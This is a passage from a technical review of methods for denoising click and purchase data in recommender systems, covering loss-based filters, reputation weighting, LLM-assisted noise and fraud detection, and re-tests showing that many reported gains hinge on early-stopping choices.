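The average and variance of the losses ignore their order. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, use the order to separate hard examples from wrongly labelled ones in image classification. They record each image's loss over the last 25 epochs and the average loss of a small set of correctly labelled images over the same epochs. An image's score is the correlation between the two series:

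score(i) = ρ( v(i), v(ref) )

where v(i) is the image's series of losses, v(ref) is that of the reference set, and ρ is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A hard example can have a large loss throughout and still score close to 1, as long as its loss falls when the reference loss falls.

| Loss in five successive epochs | Average | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.20 | |
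| Hard but correct: 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.9, 2.7 | 3.26 | above 0.99 |
| Wrongly labelled: 2.5, 2.9, 2.4, 3.0, 2.8 | 2.72 | −0.43 |

In this made-up case, a filter based on average loss would drop the hard example first, while a filter based on correlation would drop the mislabelled one.

Qin and colleagues added the score to existing methods that speed up training by skipping some images in each epoch. On CIFAR-100 images with real human labelling mistakes, one such method, InfoBatch, reached 56.0% accuracy when it skipped about half of the data, and 60.7% with the score added. The largest gain over InfoBatch was 6.3 percentage points. InfoBatch normally skips images with small losses and keeps those with large ones, the reverse of T-CE, so it tends to keep wrongly labelled images. A gain over InfoBatch therefore doesn't imply a gain over T-CE.

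The method needs a reference set that is at least fairly clean. Ten correctly labelled images were enough in nearly every setting, and so was a set that an existing method had picked out as probably clean. With a random sample of the noisy training data as the reference, accuracy was about 54%, compared with 56% to 57% for a clean reference. A recommender could use interactions with five-star ratings as its reference set. Storing 25 losses for each training interaction on Yelp would take only about 134 megabytes. Qin and colleagues did not test recommenders, and the score would probably not detect coordinated fake profiles, because the losses on those profiles fall early and smoothly and so should correlate well with the reference losses.

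### Comparing interactions within one user

A loss of 1.2 can be high for one user and low for another. Suppose a reader of bestsellers has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2, and a reader of obscure novels has losses of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. If T-CE drops half of these eight interactions, it drops the second reader's entire history and keeps the first reader's one purchase that looks out of place.

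PLD, a 2025 method, instead compares each user's interactions with one another. According to *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, it resamples interactions using each user's distribution of losses, which separates clean from noisy interactions better than the distribution over all users does. In the example, the purchase with a loss of 1.2 would then stand out, and the second reader would keep most of their history. However, ranking a user's interactions always puts one last, even if the user liked them all. The method also has little to compare when a user has only three interactions.

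In the same study, PLD had a higher Recall@50 than T-CE on all three datasets with GMF, but it beat ordinary training on only one.

Comparing losses within each account could also help an attacker. In a fake profile with random fillers, the target items fit well and the fillers fit badly. A method that favours each account's best-fitting interactions would remove the fillers and concentrate training on the targets. This is an inference from how such profiles work, not a test result.

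### Comparing two models

Another way to check a doubtful interaction is to compare two different models' predictions for it. DeCA, introduced in 2021 in *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, does this on the premise that the models give similar predictions for clean interactions and diverge more on noisy ones. An accidental click has no pattern behind it, so each model fits it in its own way, if at all. A hard genuine interaction may still have enough support in the data for both models to score it similarly.

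Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because both learn from the same clicks. If thousands of similar readers clicked on a misleading headline, both models will predict the click. Both should also learn to predict the clicks of a block of fake accounts that share the same targets.

DeCA takes a lot of memory and compute because it trains more than one model. In *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, its peak memory use was 2.9 to 3.9 times that of ordinary training. For NeuMF on Yelp, it rose from about 6.5 to 25.3 gigabytes. DeCA also needed about a quarter to a half more epochs. It was less accurate than ordinary training throughout that study and in most of the comparisons by He and colleagues.

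### Reputation of users and items

If some users click without much purpose and some items are clickbait, the rest of their interactions say something about any single one. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* builds this into a method called EARD, which combines three weights after every epoch:

w(u,i) = w_base(u,i) · w_user(u) · w_item(i)

An interaction's base weight is the share of all training losses in that epoch that are at least as large as its own. The interaction with the lowest loss has a base weight of 1, and the one with the highest loss has a base weight close to 0. Since only the rank of a loss counts, one extreme loss can't distort the other weights.

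The user's weight comes from the average loss of that user's interactions. With M users, ranked from the largest average loss to the smallest, it is

w_user(u) = α + (β − α) · ( rank(u) − 1 ) / ( M − 1 )

The user who fits worst gets a weight of α and the one who fits best gets β. (This follows the paper's text, but its printed formula ranks users in the opposite order.) Items get weights in the same way. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 1.5, and a purchase has a larger loss than 80% of the training data, so its base weight is 0.2. Its final weight is 0.45 if both the buyer and the item have the best possible reputation, and 0.05 if both have the worst.

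The table gives Recall@50 with the base weight alone, the two reputation weights alone, and all three.

| Model and data | Ordinary | Base weight only | Reputation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, Yelp | 0.1020 | 0.1373 | 0.1028 | 0.1375 |
| GMF, Amazon-book | 0.0851 | 0.1143 | 0.1136 | 0.1193 |
| NeuMF, Yelp | 0.0875 | 0.1040 | 0.1173 | 0.1306 |
| NeuMF, Amazon-book | 0.0844 | 0.0912 | 0.1059 | 0.1235 |
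| CDAE, Yelp | 0.1165 | 0.1509 | 0.1426 | 0.1562 |
| CDAE, Amazon-book | 0.1024 | 0.1389 | 0.1256 | 0.1447 |

The full method improved on ordinary training by 34% to 49% in these six cases, and by 5% to 10% on MovieLens 1M. Reputation clearly helped NeuMF. For GMF on Yelp it added nothing, and nearly all of the gain came from the base weight, which depends only on the loss of each interaction. Like R-CE's weight, the base weight applies to sampled negatives, which may explain part of its effect.

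EARD needed only 6% to 14% more memory than ordinary training and has only two settings to tune. But its reputations are averages of losses, so they share the loss's errors. A tail item has large losses early in training even if its few buyers liked it, and EARD would lower the weights of its interactions twice, once for their own losses and again for the item's reputation.

Fake profiles would have the opposite effect. If a block of fake accounts makes an obscure target fit very well, the accounts and the target all get good reputations. With the settings in the example, a planted interaction could then have a weight of up to 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, more than twice its weight in ordinary training. The EARD experiments tested only natural noise, so this remains untested.

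### Adding ratings to T-CE and R-CE

All of these signals come from the same log of clicks and purchases, and no method can determine from that log alone whether a user liked an item or was misled into clicking it. Ratings and reading times can show the difference. Wang and colleagues added such feedback to their two losses in the extended version of their study, assuming that a platform knows only some of its genuine interactions.

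The experiments compare two orders of training. Finetuning trains on all interactions with T-CE or R-CE and then continues on the known genuine ones. Warm-up trains on the known genuine interactions first, so the model has already learned something about users' preferences when T-CE or R-CE starts to drop or down-weight interactions by their loss. The table shows the results for GMF on Amazon-book.

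| Recall@50 | No ratings | Finetuning | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0609 | 0.0608 | 0.0611 |
| R-CE | 0.0682 | 0.0684 | 0.0691 |
| T-CE | 0.0707 | 0.0722 | 0.0737 |

Ratings barely helped ordinary training. Two methods that use such feedback directly, one of which learns from several kinds of behaviour at once, also reached only 0.0616 and 0.0615. Warm-up raised T-CE's recall by 4%. This suggests that ratings help mainly by improving the filter's early choices, which matters most for T-CE because it tends not to revisit them.

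Many users leave few ratings or none. For them, Wang and colleagues also adjust the scores after training:

ŷ′(u) = λ · ŷ(u) + (1 − λ) · average of ŷ(j) over u's neighbours j

The neighbours are the users whose vectors are most similar after the warm-up stage, in which the model learns only from known genuine interactions. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the user's own prediction remains. Among users with known genuine feedback on less than a tenth of their interactions, the method raised Recall@50 from 0.0720 to 0.0763 with T-CE and from 0.0466 to 0.0678 with R-CE. Among all users below three tenths, Recall@50 with T-CE barely improved (0.0673 to 0.0674).

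Neither step needs much extra computation, but both need reliable labels. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, in which case the warm-up would fit the model to the raters' tastes.

### Asking a language model

Text offers another kind of outside evidence. Song and colleagues use a language model to tell hard interactions from noisy ones, as with the shopper who buys headphones and then a guitar. Their method, LLMHNI, requires a written profile of every user and item. Its main steps are:

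1. Train an ordinary recommender. For each user, pick some interactions that it scores low and some items that it scores high but the user has not interacted with.
2. Give each of these pairs to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and ask how relevant the item is to the user, on a scale of high, medium or low. Ask once with the user's profile and once with the profiles of items in the user's history.
3. Treat a pair as hard if both answers are high, and as noisy otherwise.
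4. Build a second graph of users and items without the noisy pairs and with the hard ones added, and train the recommender so that its vectors agree across the two graphs.

The method also drops random links during training to limit the damage from the language model's wrong answers. It uses the text again to sample negatives. From ten items that the recommender scores high, it picks the one whose description is least similar to the user's profile, so the negative is less likely to be something the user would have liked.

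On Amazon book data, LLMHNI raised LightGCN's Recall@20 from 0.1415 to 0.2040, while T-CE reached 0.1499. On Yelp, LLMHNI raised it from 0.1011 to 0.1594, and T-CE reached 0.1216. LLMHNI's gain over ordinary training averaged about 45% across three datasets. Most of this gain seems to come from using text at all, rather than from separating hard from noisy interactions. LLaRD, an earlier method that uses a language model to denoise interactions, cannot identify hard samples, according to Song and colleagues, yet it reached 0.2028 on the book data and 0.1574 on Yelp. When they removed any one of four components from LLMHNI, its recall on the book data fell by 9% to 13%, to below LLaRD's.

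LLMHNI was also tested with made-up interactions amounting to 5% to 20% of the data, and its accuracy fell less than that of its rivals. These interactions were scattered and did not come from coordinated accounts.

Under the strict rule in step 3, the method would treat a user's first gardening purchases as noise, because nothing in the text links them to earlier purchases. The answers also measure whether an item is plausible for a user, not whether the user enjoyed it, so an article with a misleading headline about cycling would look highly relevant to a cyclist.

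Training took 7.0 seconds per epoch on the book data, compared with 1.0 for ordinary training and 1.2 for T-CE. These times exclude the language model calls, which happen before training.

### Weighting whole accounts

A language model can also judge an entire history instead of a single pair, which is closer to what a platform under attack needs to know. Methods that weight whole accounts multiply everything an account contributes to the training loss by one number. For ratings, such a loss has the form

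Σ (1 − p(u)) · ( r(u,i) − r̂(u,i) )²

where p(u) is the estimated probability that account u is a fraud, r is the recorded rating and r̂ is the predicted one. An account with p = 0.9 then has a tenth of its normal influence on the model, however well its individual ratings fit.

GraphRfi (2020) estimates the fraud probability and trains the recommender at the same time. It combines a graph network, which produces the user vectors, with a classifier that labels accounts as genuine or fraudulent. According to *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), GraphRfi assumes that fraudsters behave unpredictably, so it looks for accounts whose recorded behaviour differs from the recommender's predictions. This applies the small-loss assumption to accounts. Some attacks are designed to violate it. The DP attack, for example, builds its fake profiles from the predictions of a model it has already poisoned,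 so a recommender can predict them well.

LoRec, which comes from the same group as VAT, adds a language model to the fraud estimate. The recommenders it protects are sequential, meaning that they predict a user's next item from the order of the previous ones. LoRec works alongside the recommender as follows:

1. A small network, the calibrator, summarises each account's history from the recommender's item vectors and its predictions of each next item. It turns this summary into a fraud probability.
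2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads the same history as text, with item titles and categories, and assesses how likely the user is to be a fraudster. Training pulls the calibrator's summary towards a vector taken from this assessment.
3. The calibrator learns from a set of known fake accounts. All accounts in the real data count as genuine at this stage, including any hidden fakes.
4. At intervals during training, LoRec compares each account's fraud probability with the average over all accounts. An account above the average loses one point, and those points are shared out equally among the accounts at or below it.
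5. The account's weight is σ(points) / σ(starting points), where σ is the sigmoid function.

Suppose every account starts with 2 points and a fifth of the accounts are above the average at each update. After five updates, an account that was above the average every time has −3 points and a weight of 0.05. A genuine user who was above it twice has 0.75 points and a weight of 0.77. One wrong judgement therefore does limited harm, and later updates can correct it. Fake accounts should lose points on average, provided that the calibrator gives most genuine users low probabilities and only a few of them high ones.

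Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with SASRec, a sequential recommender, on Amazon reviews of video games and of art supplies, and on MIND, a dataset of news clicks. Fake accounts made up 1% of the users and promoted five very unpopular items. Both methods learned from fake accounts generated by a bandwagon attack, so the random, DP and Rev attacks were new to them. The table shows attack success (T-HR@50). The Rev attack ran out of memory on the two larger datasets. "Language model only" is a version that estimates fraud from Llama 2's assessment without the recommender's vectors.

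| Data and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | Language model only | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, random | 0.889% | 0.819% | 0.303% | 0.068% |
| Games, bandwagon | 0.904% | 0.895% | 0.235% | 0.105% |
| Games, DP | 0.458% | 0.506% | 0.319% | 0.103% |
| Games, Rev | 0.858% | 0.950% | 0.432% | 0.080% |
| Arts, random | 5.646% | 5.331% | 1.338% | 0.576% |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.078% | 3.542% | 0.679% | 0.436% |
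| Arts, DP | 1.978% | 1.814% | 0.790% | 0.440% |
| MIND, random | 0.215% | 0.118% | 0.044% | 0.005% |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.259% | 0.206% | 0.219% | 0.012% |
| MIND, DP | 0.099% | 0.123% | 0.051% | 0.004% |

GraphRfi made every random and bandwagon attack less successful, though often only slightly, but made three of the four optimised attacks more successful. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness to differences between the attacks and its training examples. This explanation fits the DP and Rev results, but on two of the three datasets GraphRfi reduced the success of the random attack more than that of the bandwagon attack, which it was trained on. Zhang's team had also adapted GraphRfi from rating prediction to sequential recommendation, which may have weakened it.

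LoRec reduced attack success by 78% to 98% in all ten cases. The language model alone worked well on the Amazon data but barely helped against the bandwagon attack on MIND, so the recommender's own vectors matter too. LoRec did not reduce accuracy. On clean MIND data, the share of users whose next item appeared in the top 10 was 11.29% without LoRec and 11.33% with it.

Both GraphRfi and LoRec require accounts labelled as fraudulent. GraphRfi needs no text, but LoRec also requires a description of every item and enough computing power to run Llama 2 on every user's history, which for MIND means more than 150,000 histories. A platform without confirmed fraudsters could generate examples with a published attack, as Zhang and colleagues did.

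Trust-GRS needs neither text nor labelled fraudsters, but it depends on a small-loss signal that an attacker can try to hide. LoRec's use of text makes hiding harder, because a fake history must also make sense to a reader. An attacker could still copy a real user's history and add one target item. Almost all of the text would be genuine, and none of the four attacks in the LoRec experiments used such profiles.

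## Do the gains hold up when the methods are re-tested?

Most of the reported gains were measured by the people who designed the method, using their own code and settings and deciding for themselves when to stop training. In *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?* (2025), Zeng and colleagues trained six denoising methods under the same rules. No method was consistently best, and part of the disagreement between earlier papers seems to come from how researchers choose which version of a trained model to report.

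### 73 experiments without a winner

Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary training with T-CE, R-CE, DCF, DeCA, a version of DeCA that starts from pretrained models, and UDT. UDT treats an interaction as a willingness followed by an action, and gives less weight to interactions where the willingness looks uncertain. Pairing these seven methods with four models (GMF, NeuMF, CDAE and LightGCN) and three datasets (MovieLens-100k, Adressa and Yelp) gives 84 combinations. The comparison covers 73 of them, because DCF was hard to adapt to CDAE and both versions of DeCA needed too much memory on Yelp.

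Training ran for 50 epochs for GMF and NeuMF, 300 for LightGCN and 500 for CDAE, with three random seeds on MovieLens and Adressa and two on Yelp. The table gives Recall@20 on the clean test set, at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

| Model and data | Ordinary | R-CE | T-CE | Highest of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, MovieLens | 0.1178 | 0.1196 | 0.1147 | R-CE |
| GMF, Adressa | 0.2178 | 0.1557 | 0.2177 | Ordinary |
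| GMF, Yelp | 0.0436 | 0.0456 | 0.0451 | DCF, 0.0572 |
| NeuMF, MovieLens | 0.1179 | 0.1215 | 0.1153 | R-CE |
| NeuMF, Adressa | 0.3119 | 0.1132 | 0.3094 | Pretrained DeCA, 0.3140 |
| NeuMF, Yelp | 0.0375 | 0.0382 | 0.0384 | DCF, 0.0499 |
| CDAE, MovieLens | 0.1148 | 0.1267 | 0.1144 | R-CE |
| CDAE, Adressa | 0.3100 | 0.2322 | 0.3085 | DeCA, 0.3187 |
| CDAE, Yelp | 0.0577 | 0.0577 | 0.0653 | UDT, 0.0708 |
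| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.1275 | 0.1241 | 0.1382 | T-CE |
| LightGCN, Adressa | 0.2226 | 0.2234 | 0.2077 | Pretrained DeCA, 0.2251 |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.0532 | 0.0376 | 0.0418 | DCF, 0.0575 |

Each of the seven training methods did best in at least one case. R-CE beat ordinary training in six cases, tied in one and did worse in five. T-CE did better in four and worse in eight, but with GMF and NeuMF it was always within 3.5% of ordinary training. A typical gain was R-CE's 3% increase in NeuMF's recall on MovieLens, from 0.1179 to 0.1215.

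These results don't overturn everything that Wang and colleagues reported. The re-test left out Amazon-book, where both of their loss functions had produced the largest gains, and it reproduced T-CE's small gain for GMF on Yelp (3.4%, against 3.7% in the published paper at a different list length). LightGCN's declines on Yelp may be partly due to the settings, because Zeng and colleagues used the values that Wang and colleagues had recommended for that dataset without ever testing LightGCN. However, the 2026 study found similar declines.

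DCF's gains on Yelp did not hold up when it was re-tested. In 2025 it beat ordinary training there by 31% with GMF, 33% with NeuMF and 8% with LightGCN. When Zeng and colleagues tested it again in 2026, on a Yelp dataset of exactly the same size, it scored below ordinary training with all three models, by 22%, 2% and 39%. The two studies used different list lengths and different rules for choosing the final model. Since the same team got opposite results for one method, a single table is weak evidence, and a difference of a few percent between papers from different teams means very little.

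### Two answers for NeuMF on Adressa

The results disagree most for R-CE with NeuMF on Adressa, the news dataset in which about 61% of clicks count as noise. The table compares the re-test with the two versions of the original paper.

| Recall@20, NeuMF on Adressa | Ordinary | T-CE | R-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 preprint | 0.3081 | 0.3158 | 0.3172 |
| Wang and colleagues, published 2021 | 0.3159 | 0.3106 | 0.3185 |
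| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | 0.3119 | 0.3094 | 0.1132 |

The text of the published paper reports gains from both losses "in all cases", but its own score for T-CE here is lower than its score for ordinary training. The re-test scores for ordinary training and T-CE are within 1.3% of the published ones, while the R-CE score is only slightly more than a third of its published value.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. In *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, T-CE scored 0.312 with the same model and dataset, with a spread of 0.003 over repeated runs. But that spread is larger than R-CE's published gain of 0.0026, so even the 2021 result is best read as showing no measurable effect.

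Different settings are also unlikely to be the cause, because Zeng and colleagues used the original authors' settings for Adressa. Zeng and colleagues did count 6,859 more clicks as noisy, but that should have changed the other two scores as well.

The most plausible explanation is that R-CE was stopped later than the other methods. On Adressa, all the methods reached similar recall early in training and then got steadily worse. For NeuMF, the validation loss of almost every method rose from the beginning, so stopping at the lowest loss would mean stopping within the first epochs, when recall was still high. R-CE delays the fitting of noise. When Zeng and colleagues trained GMF with R-CE on Adressa, the validation loss began to reflect the noise only after about 30 epochs, although test recall had been falling all along, so stopping at the lowest loss would be too late. If NeuMF behaved the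 same way, R-CE's 0.1132 comes from a late epoch and the other scores come from early ones. An error in one of the implementations is also possible. The training logs from the re-test are public, so this could be checked.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the good scores on Adressa depend on stopping training at a lucky moment, and that denoising is essentially ineffective when more than 60% of interactions are noise. I would put less weight on the noise rate than they do, since Adressa is the only dataset in the study with that much noise and is unusual in other ways. It has about two clicks per reader, counting the validation and test data, and Wang and colleagues split it by time, so the test clicks are the latest ones. With so little history per reader, a model probably learns which articles are popular during its first pass over the data and can then do little except memorise individual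 clicks.

### Why noisy validation data mislead

Researchers pick the final model by its loss on validation data, which they keep out of training. This works when the validation data resemble the test data. In denoising experiments, the validation data contain noisy interactions and the test data don't, so a model can improve on the test data while its validation loss rises.

Suppose the validation set has ten interactions, eight genuine and two noisy. An early version of the model has a loss of 0.6 on each genuine interaction and 1.0 on each noisy one, an average of 0.68. A later version has learned users' tastes better, and its loss is 0.5 on each genuine interaction and 2.0 on each noisy one, an average of 0.80. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss would select the early one, even though the later one is the better recommender.

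With LightGCN and DCF on MovieLens, the validation loss reached its minimum while the model was still underfitted, and afterwards the loss and the test performance rose together. Across the re-test, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was rarely the one with the best test performance.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Cross-entropy measures how close each score is to 0 or 1, whereas recall depends only on the order of the items. A model that becomes overconfident can therefore rank items better while its loss rises, even on clean data. To separate the two causes, one could select models by validation recall instead of validation loss, or compute the validation loss on clean data.

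### Discarding a fifth of the validation data

Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change training. At each check, they discard the 20% of validation interactions with the largest losses and average the rest. In the example of ten interactions, this removes the two noisy ones, and the average losses become 0.6 and 0.5, so the better model is selected.

They first applied it to ordinary training. The table shows the change in performance compared with ordinary training that uses the full validation set.

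| Model | MovieLens, Recall@20 | MovieLens, NDCG@20 | Adressa, Recall@20 | Yelp, Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | +4.6% | +11.9% | −6.7% | +0.7% |
| NeuMF | +0.1% | +13.1% | −1.0% | −1.6% |
| CDAE | +6.5% | +10.2% | 0.0% | +3.3% |
| LightGCN | +7.0% | +6.6% | −10.5% | +2.8% |

On MovieLens, this was enough to give ordinary training a higher NDCG@20 than any of the six denoisers with all four models. Some of the margins were tiny (0.0823 against 0.0816 for NeuMF), and ordinary training had the highest Recall@20 only with GMF. On Yelp, the effect was small and mixed. On Adressa, the remedy either reduced performance or had no effect.

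The comparison was also slightly unfair, since the denoisers still used the full validation set. Zeng and colleagues therefore applied the same rule to all six, for GMF on MovieLens. DCF's Recall@20 rose from 0.0972 to 0.1187, while R-CE got a little worse, perhaps because it already gives large losses less weight during training. Under this shared rule, ordinary training beat all six on all four measures, with a Recall@20 of 0.1232.

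In those results, T-CE and R-CE have identical scores on three of the four measures once the new rule applies. This is unlikely for two different methods and looks like a copying error. Neither method comes close to ordinary training on those measures, so the ranking probably holds, but the exact gap for these two methods is doubtful.

The remedy relies on the same small-loss assumption as T-CE and R-CE, so it fails in the same cases. Suppose a validation set has ten interactions, and the two that fit badly are genuine purchases of tail items. Model A has a loss of 0.50 on each of the eight popular items and 2.0 on each of the two tail items. Model B has losses of 0.55 and 1.0. Over all ten interactions, B has the lower average loss, 0.64 against 0.80. After the worst two are discarded, A has the lower average, 0.50 against 0.55, so the researcher picks the model that fits tail items much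 worse. The cut-off also depends on the model being evaluated, so each model is scored without the interactions it fits worst.

Filtering out a fixed 20% of the validation data suits MovieLens and Yelp, where about 16% of interactions are noisy. On Adressa, even a perfect filter at that rate would remove only a third of the noise, and 51% of the remaining validation data would be noise.

### Faults in earlier experiments

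Before choosing the six methods, Zeng and colleagues examined twelve papers on denoising published at major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They excluded BOD because it was evaluated directly on the test set during development, and AutoDenoise because it used a clean validation set. A platform with clean validation data could also train on that data, as in the warm-up experiments with ratings, so a result that depends on it is weak evidence of how well a method denoises from clicks alone.

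Tuning on the test set inflates the reported score, because the best-scoring setting is partly the luckiest. If a researcher tries fifteen equally good settings whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.003, the best score will beat the average by about 0.005, twice R-CE's published gain on Adressa. T-CE's scores varied that much on Adressa, if the reported spread is a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues searched fifteen T-CE settings and seven R-CE settings for the published paper. They tuned on validation data, according to the extended version, *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), so luck would have inflated their results less.

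Many earlier papers trained models for at most ten epochs. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained that briefly were underfitted, except on Adressa. On MovieLens, nearly all of them kept improving for 50 epochs, and LightGCN was still improving after 300. A short run can favor a method that merely learns faster over one that needs more training. For example, T-CE with its published settings for Yelp would still be raising its drop rate after ten epochs.

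The last fault is checking the validation loss every few hundred steps and stopping when it looks best. Performance fluctuates a lot early in training, so this effectively selects for a high result that occurred by chance. Zeng and colleagues recommend checking once per epoch and not tuning the number of training steps.

### Comparing filters at equal removal

Even with careful stopping, two filters can look different because one removes more data. A filter that removes very little data will mistakenly remove few genuine interactions, even if it ranks them badly.

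Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, measured how much this matters when cleaning image datasets. They corrupted 5% to 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, mostly by giving them wrong labels and otherwise by replacing them with outliers. Their cleaning method scores each image by how far its label disagrees with those of similar images, how far it lies from the centre of its cluster, and how hard it was to learn. It then sorts the images into two, three or four groups and removes the groups that look corrupted, so the number of groups affects how many images it removes.

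The table shows the case with 5% corruption, or 2,500 bad images out of 50,000. The number removed follows from the reported precision and recall.

| Groups | Images removed | Corrupted images caught | Precision | Precision when all remove 7,350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 7,350 | 98.4% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 3 | about 16,600 | 99.8% | 15.0% | about 33.5% |
| 4 | about 18,060 | 99.8% | 13.8% | about 33.5% |

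With its own cut-off, the two-group version looks more than twice as precise as the others. At equal removal the three are practically identical.

Chen and colleagues then redesigned the cleaner to protect images that are clean but hard to learn. The new version used four groups and kept the two that looked cleanest. It wrongly removed 2,289 clean images on average, compared with 7,389 for the original cleaner with three groups. But the original with four groups wrongly removed only 2,054, so the new way of measuring difficulty contributed nothing. For the original cleaner, removing fewer images accounted for between 100% and 118% of the improvement from three groups to four. A share above 100% means that the four-group ranking was slightly worse than the three-group ranking when both removed the same number of images.

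Some differences remained at equal removal, so this kind of comparison can reveal real differences as well as expose false ones. To catch 98% of the bad images at 40% corruption, the two-group ranking had to remove about 87% of the dataset, including 80% of the clean images. The four-group ranking caught as many while removing 14% of the clean images. The study tested one cleaner on images with artificial errors, so it doesn't show how much of the published gains in recommendation come from the amount of data removed.

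The same check applies easily to T-CE. If one version drops 10% of positives and another drops 25%, the difference in how many genuine interactions they lose mostly reflects their drop rates. Both should drop the same share, and so should a model that drops interactions at random. R-CE has no drop rate, but one can add up the weight it removes. In the earlier batch of ten interactions, R-CE at β = 0.2 removes 13% of the positives' total weight, so it should be compared with T-CE at a drop rate of 13%, not 20%.

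### What a fair test against fake profiles would report

Almost all of this evidence concerns natural noise. A test on poisoned data needs to report at least four results together: recommendation quality on clean data, attack success, the drop rate, and results for tail items. The made-up figures below show how much the conclusion can depend on which of these a paper includes.

| | Recall@50, all items | Recall@50, tail items | Positives dropped | Attack success (T-HR@50) |
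|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Filter A | 0.085 | 0.008 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Filter B | 0.084 | 0.019 | 5% | 0.7% |

Filter A is slightly better on overall recall and attack success, but it loses more than half of its recall on tail items and discards six times as much data. Attackers often target obscure items, so a filter can stop many attacks by suppressing obscure items in general, with little effect on overall recall.

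Evaluations should measure clean quality in a run without any attack, use the same stopping rule for the defended and undefended models, and repeat the runs enough times to show the spread. They should tune the undefended model as much as the defence, and they should also report catalogue coverage. Zeng and colleagues (2026) plotted coverage over the whole of training because methods learn at different speeds, so comparing them at a single epoch can mislead.

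An evaluation should report attack success with and without the defence for several kinds of attack, including attacks that use profiles copied from real users and attacks by someone who knows the filter. It should also report the drop rate separately for fake and genuine interactions, to show whether the filter does better than dropping interactions at random.

Fake profiles also get into the validation data unless the researcher keeps them out, which a real platform cannot do. The model soon fits coordinated profiles well, so versions that have learned the attack get a lower validation loss and are more likely to be selected. Discarding the 20% of validation interactions with the largest losses would make this worse, because the fakes would make up a larger share of what remains. A researcher testing a defence should therefore choose the stopping point using validation data that contain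 the fakes, as a platform would have to, and report attack success at that point rather than at the epoch where the defence looked best.
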